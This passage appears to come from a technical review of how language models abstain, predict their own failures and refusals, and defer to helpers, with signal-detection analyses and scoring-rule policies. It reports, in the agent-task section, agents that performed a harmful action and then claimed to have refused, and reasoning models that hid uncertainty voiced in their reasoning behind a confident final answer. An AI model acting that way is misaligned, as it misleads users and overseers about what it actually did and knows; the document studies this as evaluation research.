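Some models were also inconsistent on individual questions. Under the rule alone, they often declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, in the worst case on 40% of the questions. A fixed estimate of the chance of being right could not produce this reversal, but the stated threshold might have changed a model's estimate.

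The models might have had the right policy but no usable estimate of their chances of being correct, so Moon supplied one. The prompt included the model's own answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, and the model had to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, so they partly applied the rule to a supplied probability. But raising the threshold changed their abstention rates on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

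The added line also affected which kind of report was worth more. Forced to answer, the 12 models were right on 47% of the questions. With the line and a threshold of 0.75, they answered only 9%, and their forced answers to those were right about 85% of the time. These averages imply the following values:

| | Predictive value | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 85% | 6.6 |
| Abstaining | 57% | 1.2 |

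The corresponding d' is about 1.0 and c is about +1.5, an extremely cautious threshold for answering. The chance of a wrong answer was 57% when the model abstained, compared with 53% overall. The model's decisions to answer showed more self-knowledge than its abstentions, even though it abstained often.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3. Training on four thresholds gave more orderly results. After either kind of training, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" almost eliminated abstention at a threshold of 0.75. With the two-threshold training, this instruction raised the share of questions answered from 1% to at least 93%.

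These results are compatible with those for GPT-4o, since confidence can influence which questions a model declines while the wording largely determines how many. Larger models may also respond better to thresholds. In Kalai and colleagues' own tests, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

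### Abstention compared with P(True)

A model that abstains too often or too rarely may still choose the right questions to decline. To test this choice, Moon compared each model's abstentions with its P(True), the probability that the model gives to "true" when it judges its forced answer. P(True) is a graded version of the yes/no check. If a model abstained on 100 questions, Moon also took the 100 questions with the lowest P(True) and counted the right answers in each set. Because the two sets are the same size, the comparison does not depend on how often the model abstains.

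Under the scoring rule alone, the models' abstentions lost about 7 more right answers per 100 than abstentions based on P(True) would have (95% confidence interval 1 to 12). This suggests the models had information about their errors that they did not use when abstaining. But the difference ranged across models from 29 fewer right answers lost to 19 more. Adjusting for answers that changed between prompts gave an average of 1 more or 15 more, depending on the method.

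The result also depended on what counted as an abstention. Moon's main grader was a language model, which counted any reply that didn't commit to an answer. A simpler program counted only replies with phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. The program counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions, and the language model counted another 7.7%. Three of the four model families almost never used such phrases, so only four model versions could be compared under the program's count. For those four, switching from the language model to the program raised the number of right answers lost from 10 to 30 per 100 abstentions.

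The language model was probably a better grader than the program. In a blind check of 60 replies on which the two disagreed, the language model matched the human-reviewed labels 87% of the time, and the program matched them 10% of the time. Still, a user who reads only the first sentence of a reply would miss many of the abstentions the language model counted.

With the "I abstain" line, there was no clear difference in accuracy between the questions the models chose to answer and the same number chosen by P(True). At a threshold of 0.75, accuracy was 85% and 87% respectively, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −6 to +9 points. However, the models answered very few questions.

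### Adding an "Unknown" option

Listing an extra option can also be enough to make models abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. When the choices also included "Unknown", the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points, from about 79% to 60%. The same change made little difference on four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

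When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the irrelevant word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". In one reply, a model described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained. Depending on the model and problem set, the forced answers were right between 52.5% and 83.4% of the time, with an overall figure of 66.1%. But a coin toss would be right half the time, so these figures overstate what the models knew. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share α of the problems and guesses on the rest. The share P of right forced answers is then

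$$P = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = 2P - 1$$

The correction lowers the range from 52.5–83.4% to 5–67%, and the overall figure from 66.1% to 32%. By this estimate, the models knew the answer in about a third of the cases where they abstained.

Ling and colleagues call 32% a lower bound, but the formula allows only for complete knowledge or pure guessing. A model with 66% confidence in every answer would produce the same result without complete knowledge of any of them. Abstaining could then be sensible if mistakes had serious consequences.

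The figure also depends on whether the models changed their answers to the problems they still answered. If they had kept their original answers, the 19.8-point fall in accuracy would consist entirely of right answers that they replaced with "Unknown". Dividing 19.8 by 34.5 would then give a forced accuracy of only 57%, or about 15% after correcting for guessing. The models' original reasoning supports the lower figure. A separate program read the conclusions of that reasoning on the abstained problems, and the definite verdicts it found were right 58% of the time.

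It is also unclear whether "Unknown" was an abstention. In both sets of logic problems, the standard answers include "Unknown" for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor rule out. A model that failed to find a proof could therefore choose "Unknown" as its answer, which would be a type-1 error and not a report of doubt. The explanations the models gave when asked why they had chosen "Unknown" fit this reading. In at least 94.6% of cases, they attributed the choice to the problem being unanswerable rather than to the model being unable to solve it. The models also chose "Unknown" on 85% of the problems where it was the correct answer.

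The abstentions were still somewhat informative. Forced answers were wrong on 34% of the abstained problems, compared with 21% of all problems.

### Tasks that no one should complete

Researchers don't need to force a model to answer if they design tasks so that they know in advance whether it should abstain. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for agents with tools such as email, file storage and booking systems. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single defect that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a tool that always fails. A language model then classified each agent's final reply as abstaining or not.

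This measures something slightly different from self-knowledge, because the defect is in the task, not the agent's ability. But the same analysis applies if we treat acting as a success report and abstaining as a failure report. Liu and colleagues give d' and c for 17 models, with a positive c for models that lean towards acting. The table reverses the sign of c, so that a negative value again means a model readily claims success. The likelihood ratios follow from d' and c.

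| | d' | c | Likelihood ratio, acting | Likelihood ratio, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | −0.56 | 3.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | −0.47 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | −0.01 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | −0.85 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | −0.76 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | −0.49 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | −0.54 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

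All 17 models had a negative c, meaning they leaned toward acting, so abstaining was stronger evidence that a task was defective than acting was that it was sound. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, the two kinds of evidence were almost equally strong. GPT-5.5 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.7 at telling defective tasks from sound ones, but it was readier to act, so its abstentions deserve more trust than Claude Opus 4.7's and its actions deserve less.

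DeepSeek's newer model was much more likely to act than its predecessor, but hardly better at telling defective tasks from sound ones. The newer Gemini model improved mainly in that ability, with a sensitivity (d') 0.57 higher than Gemini 3 Flash's. It correctly abstained on about 65% of the defective tasks, compared with 44% for Gemini 3 Flash, and completed about as many of the sound ones.

The software around a model can also change its behaviour. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 to a different agent framework, the share of defective tasks on which it correctly abstained rose from 79% to 92%, while its success on sound tasks fell from 76% to 70%. They also switched the service they used to access the model, so the framework may not have caused all of the change.

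An agent's words may not match its actions. On the defective tasks, agents correctly abstained in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they avoided the harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In 2.6% of runs, an agent took the action and then said it had refused or stopped. Some agents, for example, cancelled a flight and only then correctly pointed out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

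Some defects appeared only after the agent had started work. When agents failed to abstain on these tasks, evidence of the defect had already appeared in a tool's output 74% of the time, so many of these failures were not due to a lack of information.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Abstention can also get worse as problem-solving improves. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't stated. Two models given extra reasoning training, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects their reasoning training covered most.

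The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Some expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but left it out of the final reply and gave a definite answer. Letting the models reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones.

The 24% drop could mean that the models are worse at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, more willing to answer in general, or both. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and either change would lower it. Separating the two would also require the share of answerable questions on which the same models abstained. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the comparison rests on only two pairs, so the result may not apply to newer reasoning models.

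### Predicting safety refusals

A safety refusal reflects a judgment of harm, so it is not evidence that the model can't do what the user asked. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested models on 300 requests about sensitive subjects, each in three wordings. For 75 of the requests, GPT-5.2 refused some wordings and complied with others. Rewording a request can change whether it looks harmful, but is unlikely to change whether the model knows enough to answer. Many of the refusals by the Claude and GPT models also included partial help.

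Models can still predict whether they will refuse, and the threshold affects these predictions in the same way. Gondil had four models predict their response to each request and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, then presented the request in a new conversation. In about 900 predictions, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance only 3 times. Its d' and c imply that it refused a little over 200 requests, so just under 80% of its predicted refusals came true, compared with more than 99% of its predictions of compliance.

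Gondil uses a negative c for models that lean towards predicting refusal. The table reverses Gondil's signs, so a negative c means a model readily predicts compliance. The likelihood ratios again follow from d' and c, and the largest ones are rough because they are based on very few errors.

| | d' | c | Likelihood ratio, predicted compliance | Likelihood ratio, predicted refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
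| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | +0.42 | 61 | 11 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | −0.33 | 10 | 36 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | −0.18 | 6.0 | 10 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | +0.86 | 130 | 4.6 | 80.0% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama, predictions of compliance were more reliable than predictions of refusal. The reverse was true for the other two models. Llama was more sensitive than GPT-5.2 but less accurate, because it predicted refusal far too often.

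The models predicted their own behaviour much less accurately near the boundary between requests they accept and requests they refuse. GPT-5.2 was right 96.4% of the time on requests it consistently accepted, but only 66.0% of the time on those it usually accepted. Gondil reports that the model's sensitivity (d') fell from 1.78 to 0.51 between these groups.

The fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than the fall in d'. Each request has three wordings, and a model that consistently accepts a request has refused none of them. With no refusals to tell apart from compliances, d' is undefined. A correction for empty cells that set the missing rate to 50% would give a d' of z(96.4%) = 1.80, almost exactly the reported figure. The low accuracy near the boundary is partly unavoidable. If a model refuses one wording in three, someone who knew this but not which wording it would refuse could be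 right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was about that accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better, at 78%.

Confidence ratings helped identify the more accurate predictions for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. The rest were right only about 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's most confident predictions were 96.4% accurate. GPT-5.2's were 89.8% accurate, barely above its overall accuracy. Llama's were right only 76.3% of the time, which implies that its less confident predictions were right about 94% of the time. A system that accepted Llama's most confident predictions and sent the rest to a person would have accepted the less reliable ones.

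## Designing abstention and deferral policies

A system can act on a model's reports by giving some answers, withholding others and passing the rest to a helper. The best choice for each answer depends on how likely it is to be correct and how much harm it would do if it were wrong.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average p − L(1 − p) points. This is positive exactly when

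$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Moon credits this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. The required chance of being right is 50% if L is 1, 75% if L is 3 and 90% if L is 9. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for prompts is the same rule on a different scale. Their threshold t equals L/(1 + L).

Abstaining under this rule is different from predicting failure. If L is 3, a system should withhold an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

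A yes/no check sorts answers into only two groups, so the rule applies to each group as a whole. Of 1,000 trivia answers from Gemma 3 27B, the check would leave 744 right ones and 170 wrong ones unflagged. If a mistake loses L times the points a right answer earns, giving the unflagged answers gains points overall only when L is below 744/170, or about 4.4. The 86 flagged answers include 11 right ones, so giving them gains points only when L is below 11/75, or about 0.15. When L is above 4.4, even the answers Gemma marked "Y" lose points overall, so withholding every answer scores better.

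### A thousand questions at several thresholds

With bell curves of equal spread, the best threshold for a given cost is

$$c = \frac{\ln L - \ln(\text{odds that an answer is right})}{d'}$$

The odds are 3.08 for Gemma on these questions, and Kumaran and colleagues measured its d' as 1.67. The table gives the total score on 1,000 questions, calculated from unrounded counts. The top two rows describe Gemma's actual behavior. The others assume equal spreads and a graded signal that lets the system move the threshold.

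| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 75.5% | 510 | 20 | −1,450 |
| Withhold flagged answers (c = −1.34) | 91% | 81% | 574 | 234 | −785 |
| c = −0.67, best for L = 1 | 81% | 87% | 599 | 385 | −256 |
| c = 0 | 65% | 92% | 553 | 454 | 157 |
| c = +0.64, best for L = 9 | 45% | 96% | 418 | 384 | 281 |

If L is 1, withholding the answers that Gemma flags scores slightly better than using a neutral threshold. If L is 3, the neutral threshold scores almost twice as much, which is nearly the best possible score. The two policies score the same when L is about 1.2, so Gemma's threshold scores lower than the neutral one once a mistake loses noticeably more than a right answer gains. Gemma's threshold would be the best one only if a mistake lost just a third of a point.

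### Adding a helper

Now suppose the system can pass a question to a person, a tool or another model that is right with probability h and costs k points per question. Passing it on earns h − L(1 − h) − k on average. If that is more than the 0 points for abstaining, the model should answer the question itself only when

$$p > h - \frac{k}{1+L}$$

If L = 3, k = 0.2 and the helper is right 95% of the time, each question passed on earns 0.6 points on average. The model should therefore answer only the questions it has more than a 90% chance of getting right, compared with 75% when the alternative was to abstain.

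Sending this helper only the answers that Gemma flags would raise the score from 234 to 286. The score would be 663 at the neutral threshold and 713 at c = +0.64, which corresponds to 90%. Sending the helper all 1,000 questions would score 600, more than twice as much as sending only the flagged answers.

The helper is worth using only if h is above (L + k)/(1 + L), which is 80% in this example. Here, h is the helper's accuracy on the questions it receives, which may be much lower than its accuracy on all questions.

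If several helpers are available, a further reason to prefer one is that it judges its own answers more accurately. In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, Trinh, Pham and colleagues gave each model's recent meta-d', a measure of how well its confidence tracks its correctness, to a program that learned which model to trust on a task. The combined system was more accurate than the models it chose from.

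### Which reports to act on

When a model predicts success too readily, a system should act on its predictions of failure but shouldn't skip checks because the model predicts success. Gemma's "N" is a good reason to withhold or check an answer. A "Y" raises the chance that an answer is right by only about six percentage points, so the answer needs nearly as much checking as one that Gemma never assessed.

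An overcautious model needs the opposite policy, which is to accept the answers it approves and treat the rest as unchecked. If Gemma's threshold were +1.34, 68% of the answers it didn't approve would still be right, and giving them would raise the score as long as L was below 2.2. In a real case, GPT-4o abstained on 566 of 1,000 four-option questions, and 337 of its forced answers to those were right. If L is 1, including the forced answers would raise its score from 166 to 274. If L is 3, even the answers it chose to give lose points overall, so the system should withhold every answer.

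A graded signal allows separate cut-offs for accepting, checking and withholding. Suppose a check costs v points and always shows whether the answer is right, and the system withholds the answer if it is wrong. Checking then earns p − v on average. It beats withholding when p is above v, and beats accepting without a check when L(1 − p) is greater than v. The policy is therefore:

- accept the answer if p is above 1 − v/L;
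- check it if p is between v and 1 − v/L;
- withhold it if p is below v.

With L = 3 and v = 0.3, the cut-offs are 90% for accepting an answer and 30% for withholding it. Out of Gemma's 1,000 answers, the system would accept 452, check 442 and withhold 106, for a score of about 555, compared with 454 for the best policy without checks. If each check deducts more than L/(1 + L) from the score, the system should stop checking answers and go back to a single cut-off.

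The cut-offs for automatically accepting and withholding answers use opposite ends of the confidence scale, so a model can be good enough for one and not the other. If the first accepted 5% of wrong answers and the second withheld 5% of right ones, cut-offs based on token probabilities would accept a larger share of Mistral-7B-Instruct's right answers than they would withhold of its wrong ones. The reverse holds for Llama-3-8B-Base. If these differences hold under better grading, automatic acceptance would save more checking with Mistral, and automatic withholding would catch more mistakes with Llama.

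### How much selective answering gains

Cacioli measured how accuracy changed when four small models answered only the half of the TriviaQA questions on which their token probability was highest. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one (L = 1), Llama-3-8B-Base would lose 44 points by answering all of 1,000 questions and earn 240 by answering only that half.

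The four models ranked in the same order by gain as by information ratio, partly because some had more room to improve than others. Perfect selection would have raised Llama-3-8B-Base by 47.8 points and Gemma-2 by 37.3. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved the largest share of its possible gain, 59%, although its information ratio was lower than Llama-3-8B-Base's. Llama-3-8B-Base achieved 55% and Gemma-2 achieved 47%.

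Keeping half the answers is arbitrary, and the consequences of wrong and withheld answers may justify keeping more or fewer. Cacioli sorted Gemma-2's answers into quarters by token probability. From the lowest quarter to the highest, 31%, 54%, 69% and 86% of the answers were right. These figures appear to predate the grading correction. Based on them, a system that keeps or withholds whole quarters should withhold only the lowest if L is 1, and keep only the highest if L is 3.

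More accurate models have less accuracy to gain from abstaining, but their error rates can still fall substantially. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, returned to the 20 models that had chosen whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it, and combined the two choices into a four-level score. Keeping only the higher-scoring half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers raised its accuracy from 92.7% to 97.7%, which cut its error rate by about two thirds. Llama-3-8B-Base gained five times as many percentage points, but its error rate fell only by half.

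Accuracy did not improve for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 94.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell by 0.4 points. DeepSeek R1 withdrew most of its right answers, so its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0% at half coverage and to 11.3% when only the highest-scoring tenth of answers remained. A system that relied on R1's reports without testing them first would have favored R1's wrong answers.

The four-level score also makes some of these gains unreliable. Gemma 3 1B gained 12.6 points at half coverage even though its AUROC2 was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Cacioli attributes this to the model's low accuracy, but a random half of its answers would be no more accurate than the whole. The gain more likely came from how the analysis ordered the many answers with the same score.

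### Setting the threshold outside the model

Models rarely follow a threshold stated in the prompt, but a separate program can apply one to their confidence. Moon tested this on 500 factual questions with the 12 versions of small open models. For each forced answer, the program used isotonic regression to convert the model's P(True) into a probability of being right. Isotonic regression fits the share of right answers at each level of P(True), with the constraint that this share cannot fall as P(True) rises. The program gave the answer if the probability exceeded the threshold.

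The table compares the program with the prompt that told models to reply with an answer or "I abstain". Scores are per 1,000 questions, converted from Moon's averages. Perfect selection would have scored about 474 in every row.

| | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, program | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, program | Score, prompt | Score, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 (threshold 50%) | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 50 | 184 |
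| L = 3 (threshold 75%) | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 32 | 48 |
| L = 9 (threshold 90%) | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −50 | 10 |

When a program applies the threshold, raising it can never increase coverage. At L = 1, the program scored higher than the prompt for all 12 model versions, mainly because it answered far more questions. At L = 3, the difference was too small to be clear. Even where the program did best, setting the right threshold earned less than 40% of the score available from perfect selection.

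These results also depended on having labelled answers to the same kind of questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, another set of factual questions, the program at the 75% threshold answered 29% of the questions and scored about −264 per 1,000 questions, whereas abstaining on all of them would have scored 0. The averages imply that only about 52% of its answers were right, although it had estimated at least a 75% chance of being right for each. When Moon fitted the conversion on PopQA and used it on TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still clearly beat the prompt at L = 1.

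The failure on PopQA came from the position of the cut-off. The conversion never changes the order of the answers, so P(True) ranked them exactly as well as it would have with the right conversion. If only the accuracy rate has changed and the likelihood ratios have not, a simple correction is enough:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of a right answer on the new questions}}{\text{odds of a right answer on the old questions}}$$

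For example, a 75% chance of being correct on questions that a model gets right 60% of the time becomes a 46% chance on questions it gets right 30% of the time. TriviaQA and PopQA also differ in subject and in how well known the answers are, so this correction might not have been enough for Moon's models.

Fitting a conversion for P(True) can take a modest number of labels. For OLMo 3 7B at the 75% threshold, P(True) scored −887 per 1,000 questions without any conversion, −42 with a conversion fitted on 100 labelled answers, +23 with one fitted on 200, and +36 with one fitted on all 2,540.

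### Training a model to abstain

Another option is to penalize mistakes during training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first stated the penalty in the prompt. None of 11 models abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, even when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, a method they call reinforced hesitation.

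The table shows results for versions of Qwen3.5-4B trained with different penalties and tested on hard competition mathematics. The last two columns are based on the assumption that every version, if forced to answer, would give the same answers as the version trained without a penalty.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Implied c | Implied d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – | – |
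| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | +0.1 | 1.3 |

Heavier penalties clearly moved the threshold, but there is no evidence here that they improved sensitivity. They may not have harmed it either, even though d' fell, because d' also falls as the threshold rises if confidence varies more among wrong answers than among right ones. The version without a penalty almost never abstained, so we can't tell from these results how sensitive the model was before this training.

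Under the same assumption, about three quarters of the abstentions with a penalty of 10 replaced answers that would have been right. These abstentions could still be justified, because at that penalty the rule is to answer only with at least a 91% chance of being right. But the model sometimes abstained when the rule called for an answer. In a similar experiment on logic puzzles, a version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained in 72% of attempts at one puzzle that the version trained without a penalty had solved every time. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

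A comparison with stated confidence suggests a difference in sensitivity. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another version of the model to state calibrated confidence and gave its answers only when the confidence reached L/(1 + L). At L = 10, this version got 42.7% of the problems right and 2.6% wrong. The version trained directly to abstain got 62.9% right, with almost the same share wrong (2.8%). Coarse confidence ratings may explain part of the gap. The thresholds for L = 2 and L = 5 gave nearly identical results, presumably because the model rarely stated a confidence between 67% and 83%.

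Training one model to handle all penalties by putting the penalty in the prompt worked poorly. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained versions.

Training can also target self-knowledge directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that score best. Each copy answers a question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. It earns 2 points for a right answer with a "yes", 1 point for a "no" whether its answer was right or wrong, and nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes". A copy therefore can't raise its score by answering wrongly on purpose and then saying it doesn't know.

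This training changed both sensitivity and the threshold. For Qwen2.5 3B, d' rose from 0.29 to 1.02, while c fell from +0.87 to −0.03. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" rose from 1.5 to 2.2 and that of a "no" from 1.1 to 2.3. The area under the ROC curve also increased, which a change of threshold alone couldn't produce. But accuracy rose from 36% to 51%, so some of the improvement may reflect a different set of mistakes.

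Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* that training a model to refuse can teach it when refusals are expected without teaching it to recognize poor reasoning. Common abstention scores can fail to capture this difference. They trained models to judge which of two solutions had the more trustworthy reasoning. At 14 billion parameters, this raised the average mathematics score by 2.2 points and the F1 score for abstaining on unanswerable questions by 5.6 points, compared with standard training.

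F1 combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, so abstaining more often can raise F1 even if the model is no better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. That ability is measured by d', which can be estimated from the rates published for a model with 32 billion parameters. When the prompt invited abstention, F1 rose from 68.8 to 73.9 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the implied d' rose only from 1.71 to 1.78. The model abstained on more of the unanswerable questions mostly because it abstained more readily in general.

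A model can also learn to abstain well without learning anything about itself. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain using another model's record of right and wrong answers, and it chose which questions to answer about as well as it did after training on its own record. Qwen2.5-7B chose better after training on its own record, though in only one run. Knowing which questions are hard for models in general may be enough for abstention, but it is little help in finding another model that can succeed where the first fails.

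### When the helper fails on the same questions

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Errors by different people typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Two models' average errors on each item correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not clearly more similar between models from the same family, so deferring to another developer's model may not avoid shared mistakes.

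Mistakes in the answer key could make several models look wrong on the same items. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items in the estimation test as possible mistakes, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

A second model's agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, because models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they agreed on the answer about 60% of the time, and more often if both were accurate. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

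Deferral makes this worse because it selects the difficult questions, and the more reliable a model's failure reports are, the harder those questions are. If a helper were right on 95% of the questions that Gemma gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, its accuracy would be 86% on all 1,000 questions but only 65% on the 86 that Gemma flags. That is well below the 80% needed in the earlier example, so the system would do better to abstain.

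When a model abstained on a question, Mohamadi and colleagues passed the question to a version trained with a lower penalty. The questions left at each step were harder. The table counts only the answers each added version gave.

| Version added | Right answers added | Wrong answers added | Accuracy of added answers | Worth adding if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 5 | 19.8% | 2.6% | 88% | 7.5 |
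| Penalty 2 | 4.1% | 0.9% | 83% | 4.7 |
| Penalty 1 | 1.9% | 0.6% | 75% | 2.9 |
| No penalty | 1.4% | 3.1% | 32% | 0.5 |

The full sequence got 90.0% of the problems right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, while a majority vote of 16 attempts by the version without a penalty got 91.1% right. But the sequence's final step adds more than two wrong answers for every right one. A system in which mistakes matter should stop before that step and return "I don't know", or pass the question to someone with other evidence.

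### Errors that never reach the helper

A helper can correct only the mistakes it receives. If Gemma sent its 86 flagged answers to a perfect helper, the system would still give the 170 wrong answers that Gemma hadn't flagged, and its accuracy would be 83%. At the neutral threshold, a perfect helper would bring accuracy to 95%, but it would have to answer 348 questions. To reduce the remaining errors, the system has to send the helper more questions, or the model has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones better.

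People who review only flagged answers never see the errors in unflagged ones, so they should also check a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how common those errors are. For Gemma, a sample of 100 would contain about 19 mistakes, with a standard error of about 4. The sample should be random because a model's most confident mistakes may look the same as its right answers.

### What to measure again after a change

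A change of model, prompt or subject can invalidate a cut-off without visible signs. The most direct check is to draw a new sample of questions, force an answer to each and grade them all, including those on which the system would abstain. This gives the accuracy rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If only the accuracy rate has changed, the correction to the odds may be enough. If the hit and false-alarm rates have both moved along the old ROC curve, the system needs a new cut-off. If the curve has dropped, no cut-off will restore the old performance.

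Further training can shift a model's confidence. Moon compared four model families before and after preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people or other models prefer. On multiple-choice questions, the probability the models gave to their chosen answer, minus their accuracy, rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, with AUROC moving by less than 0.02 in every family. But a confidence cut-off chosen before this training would have let more wrong answers through.

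Adding a single line to a prompt can change how often a model abstains more than a large change in the stated threshold does, so the abstention rate and both error rates should be measured again whenever the prompt changes. The test prompt should exactly match the deployed prompt, including instructions about length and format.

A model's sensitivity, like its accuracy, can change with the subject. In the 20-model battery, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC2 was 0.97 on executive function, 0.67 on learning, and 0.49 on the task in which models decide before answering whether to attempt a question. Cacioli found that every model that passed the overall screen scored below 0.55 on at least one task. A cut-off based on an average across subjects can therefore work well for some questions and select almost at random for others.
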